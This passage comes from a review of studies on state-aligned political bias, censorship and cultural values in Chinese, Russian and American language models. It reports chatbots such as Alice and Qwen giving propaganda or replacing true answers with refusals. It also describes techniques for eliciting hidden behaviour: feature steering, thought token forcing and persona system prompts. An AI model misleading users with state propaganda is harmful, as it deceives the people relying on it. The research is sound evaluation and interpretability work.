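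Even for Qwen, a base score near zero might not mean that the model had no preference. Its base model put 99.8 percent of its probability on A and B, so it had learned that a letter comes next, but it may not have connected the letter to a country. Post-training could expose a preference the model already had by teaching it to answer questions. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule this out. One could check by showing the base model a few solved multiple-choice questions on neutral subjects before the test, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to whole sentences such as "China acted more justifiably" and "Japan acted more justifiably".

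The paper's title attributes the shift to "the humans", which goes further than the evidence. Post-training uses data too, and developers don't publish enough about it to show whether example conversations, ratings or safety training caused the shift. The test also doesn't show whether developers had a deliberate political aim or the shift was a side effect of making the model helpful or cautious.

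Evidence from models' internal activity also points to post-training. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied nine open-weight models from five developers. Internal activity differed between questions about sensitive Chinese subjects and comparable harmless ones, both in models that answered factually and in models that answered with propaganda. When Frank removed the activity associated with sensitive subjects from four models, three gave accurate answers and the fourth invented historical events. Those three models had therefore learned the facts, and something else determined whether they used them.

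Qwen also changed between generations. Frank found that its refusal rate fell from 25 percent to zero over three generations, while the slant of its answers rose to the top of the scale. A judge model scored the slant. Frank found that such judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact score.

### Does the prompt language amplify it?

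Mistral provides the strongest evidence for amplification. Its score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, the largest rise of any model. But the share of probability it assigned to A and B also rose, from 9 percent to about 60 percent, so the two scores are hard to compare. Bladon and Bent's table gives five other chat models positive scores in French, including a higher one for Gemma (+0.57), although they call Mistral's the only positive score for France after post-training.

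The study gives no good evidence that post-training generally makes models more sensitive to Chinese prompts, even if it did so for particular models such as Mistral. Five of the seven chat models moved towards China when the prompt changed from English to Chinese, which could easily be chance (p = 0.45). The base models moved too, and the chat models moved only 0.20 further on average (p = 0.66).

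Qwen's log-odds instead fell from +2.91 in English to +1.92 in Chinese and about +0.9 in French. Bladon and Bent suggest that Qwen was already too pro-China in English to rise further. That might explain why its log-odds didn't rise, but not why they fell, and log-odds have no upper limit. Perhaps Alibaba's post-training had more effect in English.

A test in China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) fits this idea. The group asked Qwen in Chinese, Danish and English whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk. According to Lingua Sinica, the Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how China manages public opinion, while the English ones resembled foreign ministry statements. The test covered only one question, but it suggests that Chinese prompts may not always produce the most propaganda.

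### How training data can still matter

The base models provide some evidence for the training-data explanation. All seven moved towards China when prompted in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If the direction were random, all seven would move the same way only one time in 64. Chinese pre-training text that favours China would produce this pattern, but the Chinese prompts, which imitate the style of Xinhua, might also produce it.

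*It's the Humans, Not the Data* also conflicts less with Waight and colleagues' findings than its title implies. Their Llama experiment showed that state media *can* change a model's answers, while Bladon and Bent asked where a preference first becomes visible in models that companies have released. Waight and colleagues measured how favourably a model describes China's government, and Bladon and Bent measured whose side it takes in an incident abroad. A model might learn from state media to call China a democracy without taking a side in an incident involving a stray aircraft.

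The stages could also work together, with pre-training supplying a preference and post-training bringing it out or suppressing it. Separating these possibilities would take an experiment that varies both. Researchers would pre-train two copies of one model, with and without state media, and give each copy two versions of post-training, one from a Chinese developer and one from an American developer. That makes four chat models:

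- If pre-training is responsible, the copies that read state media will be more pro-China after either kind of post-training.
- If post-training is responsible, the Chinese version will make both copies more pro-China by about the same amount.
- If post-training brings out what pre-training supplied, the Chinese version will have a larger effect on the copy that read state media.

This would be expensive, and Chinese developers would have to share their post-training data. A cheaper test would be to post-train Qwen's published base model on a public, non-Chinese dataset. If the resulting chat model still favoured China, the preference was probably already in the base model. Bladon and Bent propose testing a model such as OLMo, whose developers publish versions saved at successive stages of training. That would show the stage at which a preference appears, but not whether text from earlier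 in training had made it more likely to appear.

### A feature for Chinese government alignment

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) looks for differences inside the models instead of testing their answers. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each fragment of text it processes. A crosscoder is a separate program trained to reconstruct two models' activations from a shared dictionary of "features". Each feature is a fixed pattern of numbers that tends to occur with a certain kind of content, and only a few hundred are active at a time.

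The researchers trained their crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced on web text and chatbot conversations. Its dictionary had 131,072 features, with 90 percent shared between the models and 5 percent reserved for each. A feature in Qwen's reserved share can help rebuild only Qwen's activations, so it may point to something that Llama lacks or represents differently. Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature after reading the ten texts that activated it most.

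One of the Qwen features concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. To find out what it did, the researchers changed its strength while the model was writing:

new activations = old activations + strength × feature pattern

A positive strength adds the feature, and a negative one subtracts it. Unmodified Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature made it answer more truthfully. Across 30 prompts, Claude's ratings of alignment with the party's narratives rose and fell with the feature's strength, and the text stayed coherent. The same change made almost no difference to Llama. The strengthened Qwen began to write about the party even when the prompt concerned another country, so the feature is specific to China rather than to propaganda in general.

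Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but weakening it had no interpretable effect. The researchers found the Chinese feature in all five crosscoders they trained and the American one in four. Narrower Qwen features, such as those for Taiwan's sovereignty and the status of Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three.

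This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the feature changed the answers. But earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological features, and most of the supposedly exclusive features matched no meaningful difference between the models. The researchers also relied on Claude to describe the features and score the results.

Jiralerspong and Bricken don't say whether the feature came from deliberate training or from the data. They found a similar one in a DeepSeek model when they compared it with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it isn't an independent case. Searching for the feature in Qwen3's base model would help show where it came from, but in the researchers' early tests, crosscoders didn't work well for separating base models from their chat versions.

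### Qwen's apparent instructions

Researchers can also investigate what lies behind a model's answers by interfering with its written reasoning. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes a technique called thought token forcing, in which the researcher writes the first words of the reasoning and the model continues from there. The group asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation and made its reasoning begin with a sentence about remembering its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China", followed by the start of a numbered list.

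Qwen3 completed the list with instructions to keep the answer positive and constructive, focus on China's achievements, avoid negative statements, use specific examples and write in English. The list stayed the same over repeated attempts. Qwen3's answer was entirely favourable, although the Pew Research Center's 2025 polling found that views of China around the world were broadly negative but improving. When the question was about human rights, the list also included an instruction to avoid direct references to Western countries or their standards.

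The opening sentence is leading because it asserts that such instructions exist. A language model tends to continue with whatever is plausible, so the list could be a guess at what a Chinese developer would want rather than instructions from its training. Getting the same list several times is only weak evidence that it came from training, since a model can repeat a guess just as consistently.

The comparison with other countries is more useful. Given the same opening, Qwen3 produced lists for the United States, Kenya and Belgium that included giving neutral and objective answers. This suggests that the model associates China in particular with positive treatment, whatever the source of that association. China Media Project also treats it as significant that the lists for Kenya and Belgium included avoiding political topics and the American list did not. But the American list included avoiding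 phrases that readers might interpret as political statements, so this difference is small.

China Media Project notes that it is still testing the method, but such caveats became weaker as the story spread. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* mentions that the researchers "goaded" Qwen3, but describes the list as the model's "internal parameters" and refers to what the model "had been instructed" to do. No one has shown that Alibaba wrote these instructions. Giving an American reasoning model the same opening sentence would test whether the wording alone is enough to produce a list that favours China.

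## Russian models: GigaChat, YandexGPT and Alice

Like China, Russia controls its news media and has its own language models, so these models offer a second test of whether a model takes on the politics of its home country. But researchers have studied Russian models far less than Chinese ones, and some of the tests below have only a few questions.

### The companies and the pressure on them

Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, makes GigaChat. Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine, makes the YandexGPT models and the popular assistant Alice. Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors in 2024. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that state censorship heavily influences Yandex and its search engines, and that sanctions and regulation since 2022 have left people in Russia with little access to Western chatbots.

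In May 2024 Russian officials criticized domestic chatbots for avoiding political questions. According to The Moscow Times (2024), Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained about Alice and about Marusia, an assistant from the social media company VK. Neither would answer questions about the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the massacre of Ukrainian civilians in Bucha. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about the seizure of Russian assets and about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist. The Lithuanian site Res Publica reports that he also threatened Yandex with "foreign agent" status.

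Refusing is therefore politically risky for Yandex, much as the limit on wrongful refusals makes it risky for Chinese developers. Because Russia made it a crime in March 2022 to spread "false information" about its armed forces, an honest answer about Bucha could also be risky, which leaves the official version as the safest answer.

In the ethics statement of *GigaChat Family* (2025), Sberbank's GigaChat team opposes the use of its work for censorship or disinformation, and says that the API "includes a censorship filter to mitigate inappropriate content". The paper doesn't list the topics the filter blocks or say whether any are political. Sberbank has also published open-weight versions of GigaChat.

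The paper also reports that about 64 percent of the web text used for training was in English and only 26 percent in Russian, so even a model built for Russian speakers learned largely from English pages. In post-training, professional trainers rated answers for accuracy and safety, among other things, but the paper doesn't explain what they counted as accurate on a subject such as the war.

### Political figures in six languages

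Noels and colleagues ran the largest comparison of Russian models with others. They chose 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and military figures who all have Wikipedia articles in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by the person's name, in every one of these languages that it supports.

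The study counts 14 models, including Gemini twice because of its two filter settings. Seven are American, three Chinese, two Russian (GigaChat Max and YandexGPT 4 Lite), one French and one Israeli. The model versions date from around late 2024.

To find hard censorship, the researchers collected API error messages and had a judge model compare every other answer with the person's Wikipedia page and mark it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. They set the mismatches aside as hallucinations. For example, one model described a boxer named Dmitry Pavlov instead of the Pavlov in the sample.

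Only 3.3 percent of the 156,486 answers were refusals, but GigaChat and YandexGPT refused far more often than most of the other models. Both refused very often in Russian, and YandexGPT also did in Spanish. No model from outside Russia clearly refused most in its home language. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral refused most in Arabic, and Claude and GPT-4o in Chinese.

The Russian models also refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, as DeepSeek and Qwen did when asked about people born in China. But Gemini, at its default filter setting, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A company's caution about its own country's politicians therefore isn't enough to show state pressure.

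Ignorance is a poor explanation for the Russian results. Some answers counted as refusals because the model wrote that it didn't know the person, and a small model such as YandexGPT 4 Lite might do that often. But if ignorance caused the refusals, they should be rarest when a Russian model is asked in Russian about a Russian-born politician, because those are the questions it should be best able to answer.

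GigaChat and YandexGPT also repeated canned refusals word for word. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely did this, and the other models never did. When the researchers asked YandexGPT about Hunter Biden in Russian, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page. Canned refusals suggest a filter, but not conclusively, because R1 gives stock replies too. YandexGPT varied the wording of many other refusals, so its post-training may also have made it cautious.

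To measure soft censorship, a judge model read each description and noted whether it said the person had advanced or harmed each item on three lists, covering human rights, the UN's development goals and international crimes. An accusation or piece of praise counted as expected if at least 80 percent of the models included it.

YandexGPT, Wenxiaoyan and Claude tended to omit the most. All three also write shorter answers, which leave out more of everything. Most of the models are Western, so the method may count a fact as expected because Western models tend to mention it. The 80 percent rule also leaves few cases for some countries. For example, enough models accused only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures of any crime. The researchers call these results "not clear cut". According to their abstract, models rarely combine hard and soft censorship, but YandexGPT stands out for both.

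### Seven questions about the war in Ukraine

Unlike most of these politicians, the war in Ukraine is the subject of a single official story that a Russian model could repeat. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, describes an EU-funded audit that his project, Policy Genome, published in January 2026. He asked six chatbots seven questions about well-known Russian claims, including whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, who shot down flight MH17 and whether Ukraine had secret American bioweapon laboratories.

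| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Refused 6 of 7 | Mostly refusals or pro-Kremlin answers | Endorsed Kremlin claims in 6 of 7, no refusals |
| DeepSeek | Accurate | Accurate | Endorsed Kremlin claims in 2 of 7 |
| ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | No endorsements | No endorsements | No endorsements |

Samokhodskyi's percentages are based on few answers. According to Res Publica, two independent evaluators scored 126 answers (7 questions × 6 chatbots × 3 languages), so each chatbot answered each question only once per language. The 86 percent for Alice in Russian is six answers out of seven. Even if the seven questions were a random sample of questions about the war, Alice's true rate could be anywhere from about 42 to nearly 100 percent. They were not random, since Samokhodskyi chose subjects on which Russia spreads false claims. Still, six out of seven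 is a very bad result, and some answers were blatantly false. Alice replied that the Bucha massacre was staged and that Nazis run Ukraine.

DeepSeek's change in Russian is less certain. It called the Maidan revolution a "coup" and the invasion a "special military operation", terms it avoided in the other two languages. But if two such answers were distributed at random among DeepSeek's 21, there would be a one in ten chance that both were in Russian. Samokhodskyi, in *I tested Russia's AI*, sees the shift as a sign of "emerging alignment" between Russian and Chinese information spaces. Russian-language training text could cause the shift without any such alignment, and would also explain why DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian.

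The four American chatbots were accurate 86 to 95 percent of the time. Samokhodskyi mainly criticizes them for presenting established facts as a matter of perspective in 5 to 19 percent of cases. When he asked who provoked the conflict, for instance, Grok called the question "highly contentious". He is right that Russia's responsibility for the invasion is an established fact. But asking who "provoked" the conflict, rather than who invaded, invites a discussion of motives and earlier events, so the wording may explain part of this result.

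### The answer that Alice replaced

Samokhodskyi also recorded his screen as Alice changed an answer. He had asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice correctly answered that Russian forces were responsible, then replaced the answer with a refusal seconds later. Pan and Xu saw something similar when Ernie Bot erased a conversation.

The recording is good evidence of a filter that checks an answer while or after the model writes it. In this case the model gave the true answer and something else removed it, although Samokhodskyi's title describes Alice as "trained to lie".

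In Russian, Alice wrote false answers at length, which a filter that blocks answers can't explain. The false answers could come from the model's weights, Yandex's standing instructions or web pages that Alice consulted. Res Publica cites a 2022 study in which Yandex's search engine was more likely than Google or Bing to return false claims about "US biolabs in Ukraine". If Alice relies on the same search results, it could repeat propaganda that its weights alone would not produce.

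The audit can't separate these causes. In *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, Samokhodskyi says its goal is to evaluate accountability and bias, "not to prove intent or infer causality". He elsewhere calls Alice an "information weapon", which goes beyond what he set out to test.

The audit, in which Alice refused in English but never in Russian, also seems to contradict Noels and colleagues, who found that YandexGPT refused most in Russian. The two studies tested different products more than a year apart and asked for different things. If the state has an official answer, as it does on Bucha, a Russian company can give that answer to Russian speakers and avoid the subject with everyone else. A request to describe a politician has no official answer, so refusing may be safer.

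Alice may also have changed. In May 2024 Fadeyev complained that it would not discuss Bucha, and by January 2026 it was giving the Kremlin's version in Russian. The officials' pressure could explain the difference, but two observations don't establish a trend, and Yandex could have replaced the underlying model for other reasons.

Alice does answer some questions about the war. In July 2026 Russia Matters, a research project at Harvard, asked five chatbots from different countries nine questions. Alice dated the start of the war to 24 February 2022, as did Claude and Mistral. Only the Ukrainian chatbot gave 2014, the year Ukraine officially considers the start of Russia's war.

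### Is the control in the service or the weights?

A small informal test allows a rough comparison between the GigaChat service and the downloadable model. The tester downloaded GigaChat 3, which has 702 billion parameters, and ran it without Sberbank's filters. Claude wrote 21 questions on politically sensitive subjects in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine, and GigaChat answered them in English and Russian. The tester then did the same with Qwen3, using questions about China, and put both sets of questions to GPT-4o for comparison. Claude also scored the answers.

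| Model | Subject | Pro-government in English | Pro-government in Russian or Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 | Russia | 0 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | Russia | 1 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
| Qwen3 | China | 19 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | China | 4 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

GigaChat refused only two questions in English and three in Russian. It gave no more pro-Russian answers than GPT-4o did, and gave them only in Russian. On these questions, there is no sign that GigaChat's Russian origin affected its answers, though the language may have. Qwen followed the official line almost every time in both languages, so its origin clearly mattered.

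The gap between 19 and 3 partly reflects the questions. GPT-4o also gave more pro-government answers on China than on Russia, which suggests that Claude's questions about China drew such answers more easily or that Claude scored the answers to them more strictly. Comparing each model with GPT-4o allows for this. In the local language, Qwen gave ten more pro-government answers than GPT-4o, while GigaChat gave the same number as GPT-4o.

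The evidence suggests that Sberbank controls GigaChat more through its service than through the model's weights. The developers disclose a filter in the API, Noels and colleagues found canned refusals there, and the downloaded model answered most of the sensitive questions without taking Russia's side. The large share of English in GigaChat's training text might also help explain the mild answers, if Sberbank used a similar mix for GigaChat 3.

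This is still thin evidence. The canned refusals appeared in tests of GigaChat Max, an earlier model, with questions about individual politicians rather than the war. No person checked Claude's scores. Even if we treat the questions as a random sample, three answers out of 21 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 36 percent. A better test would put the same questions to one version of GigaChat through both Sberbank's service and the downloaded weights, as Arbabi and Kerschbaum did with two hosts for R1.

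All the evidence on Yandex comes from its services. The replaced answer about Bucha shows that Alice can produce at least one true answer that users aren't meant to see, but it doesn't show why Alice writes propaganda in Russian. Alice gave six pro-Kremlin answers and GigaChat gave three, but the two come from different companies and were asked different questions, so comparing them can't show where either company exercises control.

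### Cold War disputes and the "Chinese patriot"

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) tested GigaChat-Max on 109 historical events, each involving two of the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, they wrote a neutral description and a statement of each country's view, without naming the country that held it. The model had to choose one of the two views, or answer that both were equally correct or that both were incorrect or misleading.

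The table gives the choices for the 25 events between the Soviet Union and the United States, with prompts in English.

| Model | Soviet view | American view | Both correct | Both incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-Max | 28% | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 76% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12% | 52% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16% | 24% | 52% | 8% |

GigaChat, the Russian model, chose the American view more than twice as often as the Soviet one. It also chose the British view (55 to 27 percent) and the Chinese view (45 to 21 percent) more often than the Soviet one. GigaChat picked the Soviet side against the United States more often than the other models did, but only by three or four events. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini both chose the Soviet view over the Chinese one more often than GigaChat did.

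These results are hard to apply to present-day Russia, because a model could reject the Soviet account of the Korean War but still repeat the Kremlin's account of Bucha. The statements themselves may also have influenced the models' choices. Salnikov and colleagues produced some of them with Grok, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, then reviewed and edited them. In their example on the Greek civil war, the American statement describes what the Truman Doctrine did, while the Soviet one refers only vaguely to "external interference" and solidarity. A model might choose the American statement because it is more specific. One of the researchers also works for Sber AI, part of the group that makes GigaChat, though the study's results are not favourable to the model.

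GigaChat's choices were also unstable. In disputes between the United States and China, it chose the American view 71 percent of the time when the statements were unlabelled, but 14 percent when each statement was labelled with its country. With the labels, it usually answered that both statements were equally correct. Asking the models to be unbiased had a much smaller effect.

The researchers then swapped the country names, so that the American view was labelled as China's and the Chinese view as America's. Llama rejected both statements 76 percent of the time and Qwen 67 percent. This was arguably the right answer, because a statement that credits a view to the wrong country is misleading, though Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the models were confused. GigaChat rejected both statements only 14 percent of the time.

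Telling each model "You are a Chinese patriot" and asking it to answer from the Chinese perspective had a far larger effect. In disputes between China and the United States, GigaChat then chose the Chinese view 100 percent of the time, up from 14 percent. The other three models chose it 93 to 95 percent of the time, up from between 19 and 24 percent.

This shows that the models follow instructions, not that they were secretly pro-Chinese. But it matters for Alice and GigaChat because a company could turn a model with a mild Western lean into a partisan one by adding two sentences to its system prompt, without retraining it. The study didn't include a "Russian patriot", and no one has published Alice's system prompt.

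Switching the prompts from English to Russian, French or Chinese made little difference for any of the four models. This contrasts with the other language effects, but here the models only had to choose between statements that the researchers had written and then machine-translated, rather than produce an account of events from their Russian training data.

### American models asked in Russian

American models don't become sources of Russian propaganda when prompted in Russian. None of the four in the Policy Genome audit endorsed a Kremlin claim, and GPT-4o's pro-Russian answers in the informal check rose only from one to three. The link Waight and colleagues found between press freedom and favourable answers suggests there should be some shift in Russian, but these tests are too small to measure a modest one.

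Much more data exists on the sources that chatbots cite. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) reports a study by three researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. They asked Claude, Gemini, an OpenAI application and Google's AI search 54 questions about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026, covering candidates, party positions, minority rights and security. They analysed 18,263 answers, collected over ten weeks before and after the vote.

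| Share of answers citing at least one source | Russian | English | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Directly owned by a hostile state | 17.8% | 6.6% | 1.4% |

A Russian speaker in Riga was thus almost nine times as likely as a Latvian speaker to get an answer with such a source. The broader category depends on how the researchers judged influence, but the difference between languages is also large for sources that a state owns outright. An answer may cite a Russian outlet to report or reject its claim, but the citation still points the reader to that outlet, and the reader may trust it more because an American chatbot cited it.

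The likely cause is web search. A chatbot that searches in Russian finds pages in Russian, and the state controls many of the outlets that publish them. This would be a language effect, and post-training alone could not remove it, because the chatbot retrieves the text after training is over.

A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language rules out this cause by giving the models no web access. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes its 2026 test of 60 models with 75 questions in three languages. The questions cover 14 Russian narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 means the answer repeats Russian talking points.

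Anthropic's Claude models took the top places, led by Claude Fable 5 with an overall score of 95.2. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus came next, while Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. The judge was also a Claude model, which might favour answers that resemble its own. Disinformation experts at Propastop, an Estonian group, validated the judge's scoring. The benchmark is part of the Institute of the Estonian Language's leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, which publishes its data for others to check.

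A possible bias towards Claude wouldn't explain why a Chinese model ranked well above a French one. In Aleph Alpha's test on subjects sensitive in China, by contrast, Mistral ranked far ahead of the Chinese models. A model that avoids repeating one government's propaganda can therefore still repeat another's, and a good score on Russian narratives doesn't predict how Qwen will describe Xinjiang. The Decoder gives no score for GigaChat or YandexGPT. Running the open-weight version of GigaChat through the same 75 questions would be an easy way to find out whether it gives the same account of the war as Alice.

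## American values and distrust of Chinese authors in Chinese models

GigaChat usually preferred the American account of the Cold War to the Soviet one, and DeepSeek rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping. Chinese models might also lean towards America on moral questions that have little to do with Chinese politics. Earlier studies found such a leaning, but nearly all the models they tested were American. For example, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that five popular models favoured the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

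### Twenty models and two questionnaires

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. The Chinese models range from Baichuan 2 and Yi-34B, both from 2023, to Qwen3 and Kimi K2. The American ones come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

The first questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The model rates how well each one describes it, from 1 to 5. The second has 19 questions from the World Values Survey, in which the model rates from 1 to 10 how justifiable acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are. The full survey has 290 items, but Chinese respondents did not answer some of them, including those on security and political regimes. The study therefore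 provides little evidence about the subjects that China censors.

The researchers questioned each model in English and in Chinese. In each language, they told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or did not mention nationality, which made six conditions. They averaged 20 answers per question in each condition and compared the averages with the answers of 517 Chinese and 515 American people to the first questionnaire, and of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people to the second.

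People and models differ in how generously they rate everything, so the researchers first standardised each set of answers:

z = (rating − average rating) / standard deviation

They then calculated the cosine similarity between a person's 36 or 19 standardised ratings and a model's. Because standardised ratings average zero, this equals their correlation. It is 1 if the person and the model put the items in the same order with the same relative spacing, and 0 if their ratings are unrelated.

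### How far origin, language and nationality moved the answers

The models resembled American respondents more than Chinese ones on both questionnaires, even when the researchers compared each group with the models' answers in that group's language. The gap in average similarity was about 0.18 on the moral foundations and 0.30 on the values survey. The table shows how much each change narrowed it. These figures are twice the paper's coefficients, which average each effect over the two groups of respondents.

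| Change | Moral foundations | Values survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in Chinese instead of English | 0.034 | 0.084 |
| Chinese nationality instead of American | 0.028 | 0.076 |
| Chinese developer instead of American | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Origin had the smallest effect. Making all three changes would still leave a model closer to the American respondents, if we ignore some small interactions between the changes.

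Haslett and colleagues state that all 20 models answered both surveys more like Americans, but the values survey can't support that claim for every model. Five models, including DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4, refused to answer some questions in all 20 attempts, such as whether abortion is justifiable. Some of the five answered when assigned a nationality, but both analyses excluded DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4.

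### Why origin mattered on only one questionnaire

When the researchers assigned no nationality, a model's origin made no detectable difference on the moral foundations (p > 0.7). On the values survey, the gap was 0.03, or about a tenth, smaller for Chinese models.

The two gaps have different sources. Much of the gap on the moral foundations comes from the six statements about care. American respondents and the models rated these statements highest, whereas Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Chinese models put as much weight on care as American models did. Removing the six statements cut the gap by 0.056, almost a third.

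On the values survey, the gap comes from several questions. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and the models did, and found corporal punishment and claiming benefits illicitly more justifiable. This leaves more room for models from the two countries to differ. But among these questions, a model's country of origin clearly mattered only for homosexuality, which Chinese models rated as slightly *more* justifiable than American models did. The small shift towards Chinese respondents must therefore come from other questions, which the paper doesn't identify.

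The moral foundations questionnaire is also a poor test of whether a model has Chinese values. When Haslett and colleagues averaged the Chinese respondents' answers, the result was slightly more similar to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A model that reproduced the Chinese average perfectly would therefore look slightly American. All 20 models leaned towards the Americans much more than this average did, so the main finding holds, but we can conclude little from the missing origin effect. A small origin effect did appear on this questionnaire when the models were assigned a nationality.

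### DeepSeek's distance from China and the United States

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reached a similar conclusion with a third questionnaire. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The Values Survey Module, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions that yield scores on six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The researchers had two DeepSeek and four GPT models complete it 20 times in each condition, and added up the differences from a country's published scores:

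distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|, over the six dimensions

They called a total of up to 90 (15 points per dimension) strong alignment and a total of up to 120 soft alignment.

| Model | Prompt language | Assigned nationality | Distance to US | Distance to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | none | 68.5 | 298.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | none | 119.5 | 233.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chinese | Chinese | 63.25 | 243.25 |
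| DeepSeek-V3.1 | English | none | 76.25 | 245.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Chinese | none | 145.25 | 195.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | English | none | 155 | 240 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chinese | none | 182.75 | 89.25 |

Asking in Chinese moved both DeepSeek models towards China, but they stayed closer to the United States in every condition. GPT-4.1, an American model, was the only one to align strongly with China.

In the third row, when DeepSeek-V3 was asked in Chinese to answer as an average person from China, it came closer to the United States than any model did in any other condition. One would not expect this from a valid measure of culture. Most of V3's movement towards China in the second row comes from one dimension, long-term orientation, which rose from 29 to 94. Its score for uncertainty avoidance was 57.5 in all six conditions.

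The formula for long-term orientation shows a deeper problem:

score = 40 × (friend − thrift) + 25 × (pride − persistence) + C

The four words stand for the average answers to questions about doing a friend a service, being thrifty, national pride and persistence. C is a constant that the researcher chooses, and each of the other five dimensions has its own. Luther and Brown chose theirs to fit the scores of all their models into a range from 0 to 100 as well as possible. If they had made C 30 points higher, DeepSeek-V3's English answers would have been 30 points further from the United States and 30 points closer to China. With the right six constants, any one model in one condition could match either country exactly.

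Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, point out that the constants behind the published country scores are unknown, so these distances have no fixed meaning. They compare a model only with itself under different instructions, so that the constants cancel out. Luther and Brown's data show that the prompt language changed DeepSeek's answers, but they are weak evidence that DeepSeek's values are American. Luther and Brown also reworded several questions to ask about "the average person", so part of the questionnaire measures how the model describes people in general.

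*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the country that made them. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. The American models agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, for example, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

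But their main comparison uses only statements on which the two pairs of models disagreed, which exaggerates the difference. When they used all the statements, Qwen was close to Chinese values, while DeepSeek was closer to the American models on several dimensions, including acceptance of unequal power. This is partly consistent with Luther and Brown on DeepSeek, and suggests that DeepSeek may not be typical of Chinese models. Most of the differences between English and Chinese prompts were not statistically significant.

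### Identical texts with and without a Chinese author

A model's values could also affect how it judges other people's writing. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Grok 2 and Mistral Large write about 24 contested topics, from vaccine mandates to the war in Gaza. Each model wrote 50 short statements per topic, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1, once with no author named and nine times with a stated author, such as "a person from China", "a person from France" or one of the models, for a total of 192,000 ratings. *Science Advances* published the study in November 2025, but the figures here come from the preprint.

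With no author named, average agreement was generally above 90 percent. When the prompt attributed the same statements to a person from China, all four models agreed less. DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, by 6.2 percentage points over the whole set. On the three topics in international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), the drop was much larger for some models:

| Model | Change for a Chinese author |
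|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and at zero when it was attributed to "a person from China". The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* mentions reductions of "up to 75 percent" on subjects such as Taiwan. The 75 percent figure is a maximum, about three times DeepSeek's average drop on international relations.

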